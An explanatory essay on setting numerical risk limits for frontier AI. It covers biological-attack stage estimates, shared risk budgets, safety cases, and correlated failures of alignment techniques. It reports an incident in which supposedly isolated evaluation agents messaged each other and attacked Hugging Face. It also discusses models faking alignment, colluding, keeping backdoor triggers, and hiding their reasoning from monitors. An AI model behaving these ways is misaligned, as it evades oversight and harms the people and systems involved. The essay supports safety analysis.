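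An example with invented numbers shows how much those estimates matter. OpenAI's researchers have divided a biological attack into five stages, from ideation to release. Suppose one group a year attempts an attack, and that it has a 20% chance of completing each stage once it has completed the earlier ones. Its overall chance of success is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03%. If a new model raised the chance at each stage to 30%, the overall chance would be 0.24%, more than seven times as high. Now suppose the company has decided that a release may raise the yearly chance of an attack by at most 0.01 percentage points. Working backwards, the model may raise the chance at each stage only from 20% to about 21.1%.

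That small improvement is a capability threshold, but it would be very hard to detect in a test. A trial would need about 20,000 people working with the model and 20,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If experts put every stage's probability at half its true value, the overall estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

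Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could adjust its estimates until the total risk falls below the limit, and suggest asking different assessors about different stages so that nobody controls the total. But each assessor has to estimate the chance of completing a stage for groups that completed all the earlier ones. Suppose there are five stages, and a fifth of groups are skilled enough to complete them all while the rest would fail at every stage. Assessors who ignored the earlier stages would each answer 20%, and multiplying their answers would give about 0.03%, when the true figure is 20%.

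### One limit and several developers

If society accepted a certain yearly risk from frontier AI, several companies would have to share it. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting how much a model increases the risk. They point out that the increase depends on the baseline, and that it isn't clear whether the baseline should include other AI systems people can already use. They don't propose how to divide the risk among companies, but any division would have to settle this question.

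Suppose a limit allows each new model to add up to 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack. Five companies releasing four models each could add 0.2 percentage points in total, even though every release met the limit. A company might also include the models it expects its rivals to release in the baseline risk. Its own model would then seem to add almost nothing, and every company could justify reckless releases by pointing to the others.

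A fixed baseline prevents this gradual increase. In one of its tiers for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so models released since then by OpenAI or its rivals don't make a new one look safer. But this doesn't limit the total risk from all developers. Giving each of five companies a fifth of a total risk budget would limit it, but someone would have to enforce the shares and adjust them to include a sixth company. Equal shares also suit accidents better than misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

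In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for capability thresholds that would apply to all developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Such thresholds would limit each model but not the combined risk from all of them.

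Perplexity is also a very indirect measure of harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own values, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. Its main attraction is that, if everybody complied, careful developers would no longer fall behind careless ones.

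### What a safety case has to argue

Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether to release new software, and several researchers want AI developers to do the same. The authors of an early proposal, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, would divide an AI system into subsystems, assess each one and then assess what they could do together. They describe four kinds of argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

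- It is unable to cause one.
- Control measures would stop it.
- It is trustworthy, even though it could cause one.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the first argument was enough for the models of the time, because they lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms. That argument is becoming harder to use. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity.

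Arguments about ability, control and trustworthiness can back each other up, since a model causes a catastrophe of its own accord only if it is able to, the controls fail and it tries. That makes an AND gate:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{controls fail} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able, controls fail})$$

Suppose a developer estimates these three probabilities at 20%, 10% and 5%. Their product is 1 in 1,000. But a model able to cause a catastrophe may also be better at defeating controls and at hiding its intentions during tests. If the controls on such a model would fail 50% of the time, and it would try to cause a catastrophe in 20% of those cases, the product is 1 in 50, even though the chance that the model is capable is still 20%. A developer who measured the controls on weaker models would miss this higher risk.

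A safety case doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so the developer needs a limit before it can finish the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk". In safety case sketches published in 2024, Anthropic described the ideal conclusion as "a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying a system. It also thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible.

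Safety cases have a longer history in other safety-critical industries, and specialists from that tradition aren't satisfied with how they are used in AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They define a safety case as covering a system "in a given context", which suits a braking system better than a general-purpose model, which users keep applying in new contexts.

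### Seven alignment techniques and the conditions that defeat them

Developers use defence in depth, combining several safeguards because none is good enough alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

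To find out which of these cases is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
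- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system answers questions and explains observations but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

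They then asked whether each of seven conditions could make each technique fail. The table counts their answers.

| Condition | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| A model pretends to be aligned from early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
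| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| A model generalises dangerously from its alignment training | 6 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of these weaknesses. These three techniques are also the cheapest and fit the way companies already train models. A developer who combined them would have three layers of safeguards but little protection if, for example, the model had learned to pretend to be aligned.

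Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses, but they cost much more, so companies may not use them. A technique gives no protection if it isn't used, as with the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the table lists only one weakness that both share, dangerous generalisation. But they know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

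These results come from reasoning about published research, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their discussion also contradicts their table in places, treating iterated amplification as vulnerable to pretence and collusion, which would add one to each of those rows. Some experiments are consistent with their results. In a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which Dung and Mai cite, human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

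A table of this kind can help a developer choose which techniques to combine, but even a perfect one wouldn't give the combination's failure probability. It shows that two techniques can fail under the same condition, but not how often the condition occurs or how often both then fail. Those frequencies matter because if a shared condition defeated all ten techniques in the earlier example just 1% of the time, they would fail together at least 100 million times as often as they would if they were independent.

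### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

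If a designer had assigned each agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack and assumed that the agents acted independently, the designer would expect one or two of the 1,200 to join, and the chance of ten or more joining would be below one in a million. The number who joined doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other, because independent agents with a 58% chance each would also produce about 700 attackers. The messages are better evidence of influence. Once agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, so a risk estimate for a single agent in isolation no longer applies.

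OpenAI responded by depending less on any one barrier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection and concludes from the incident that sandboxing, which restricts what a model can reach, is not enough alone. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. After deployment, when the model has wider access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. This is a kind of allocation, though OpenAI describes it without numbers and judges at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

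That judgement depends on how likely the layers are to fail together. Monitors work best when a model writes out its intentions in its reasoning, so a model that learned to conceal them would weaken monitoring and alignment at the same time. Greater capability could also weaken more than one layer, since it could help a model escape from a sandbox, and OpenAI reports that more capable models have become harder to monitor. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates would therefore understate the risk.

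OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems. It could measure the dependence between containment failures and monitoring failures by recording how often the monitors catch the attempts that succeed. The result would hold only if those attempts resembled the escapes a future model would find.

### Safety cases before training continues

Safety cases usually support a decision to put something into service. In September 2026, the month it paused training of its most capable models, OpenAI argued for using safety cases earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for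 AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers haven't met before.

The earlier timing makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal evaluation. A safety case written just before a public release would have come too late. But writing one during training is harder because the system keeps changing. Earlier evidence describes a less capable model, so a case made at the start may not hold by the end.

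The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring but not deployment. Developers would review training data, store agents' records where nobody can alter them and run live monitors that can pause training automatically. They would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set the levels of such recognition that would block further progress.

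One guideline helps keep training and monitoring independent as safeguards by withholding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that decide what behaviour training rewards. If the graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it instead of behaving better, and the monitors that read the reasoning would then also miss the misbehaviour.

Most of these measures resemble aviation's levels of rigour for software more than its limits on failure rates. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage. It also said that these requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders could judge such a review more easily if they knew what level of risk would make a model fail it.

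### How far to rely on numbers

One argument for qualitative judgement is that the risks are hard to measure. The worst harms haven't happened, developers don't fully understand why their models fail, and governments hold information about attackers that companies lack. Khlaaf (2023) raises a more fundamental objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that methods built for random hardware failures don't suit AI, whose failures are systematic, and that measuring failure rates won't reveal the design flaws behind them. General-purpose models also have no defined operational domain, so there are too many possible uses to assess.

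Judgement can also lead to strict rules. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. Developers can apply such a rule without estimating a probability, just as aviation's single-failure rule applies however reliable a part is.

One reason to put a number on acceptable risk is that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state it. Koessler and colleagues argue that choosing a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable. Numbers can also show that a company is guarding against one danger a thousand times more strictly than against another that would kill as many people, which capability thresholds alone wouldn't show. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better safeguards,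 whereas a rule that prescribes today's safeguards may soon be out of date.

The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Khlaaf also rates hazards by likelihood, though for whole systems and in broad bands. One band, "occasional", runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Such bands reflect uncertainty, but they are hard to add. The combined limit for ten hazards in this band could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

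Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, which seems right for now. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limit. The limit can be precise because it expresses what people are willing to accept, but a company's estimate of the risk will be rough. An estimate above the limit could therefore require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to carry out further evaluations. Even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can justify delaying a release to reassess the risk, though it can't show that a model is safe.
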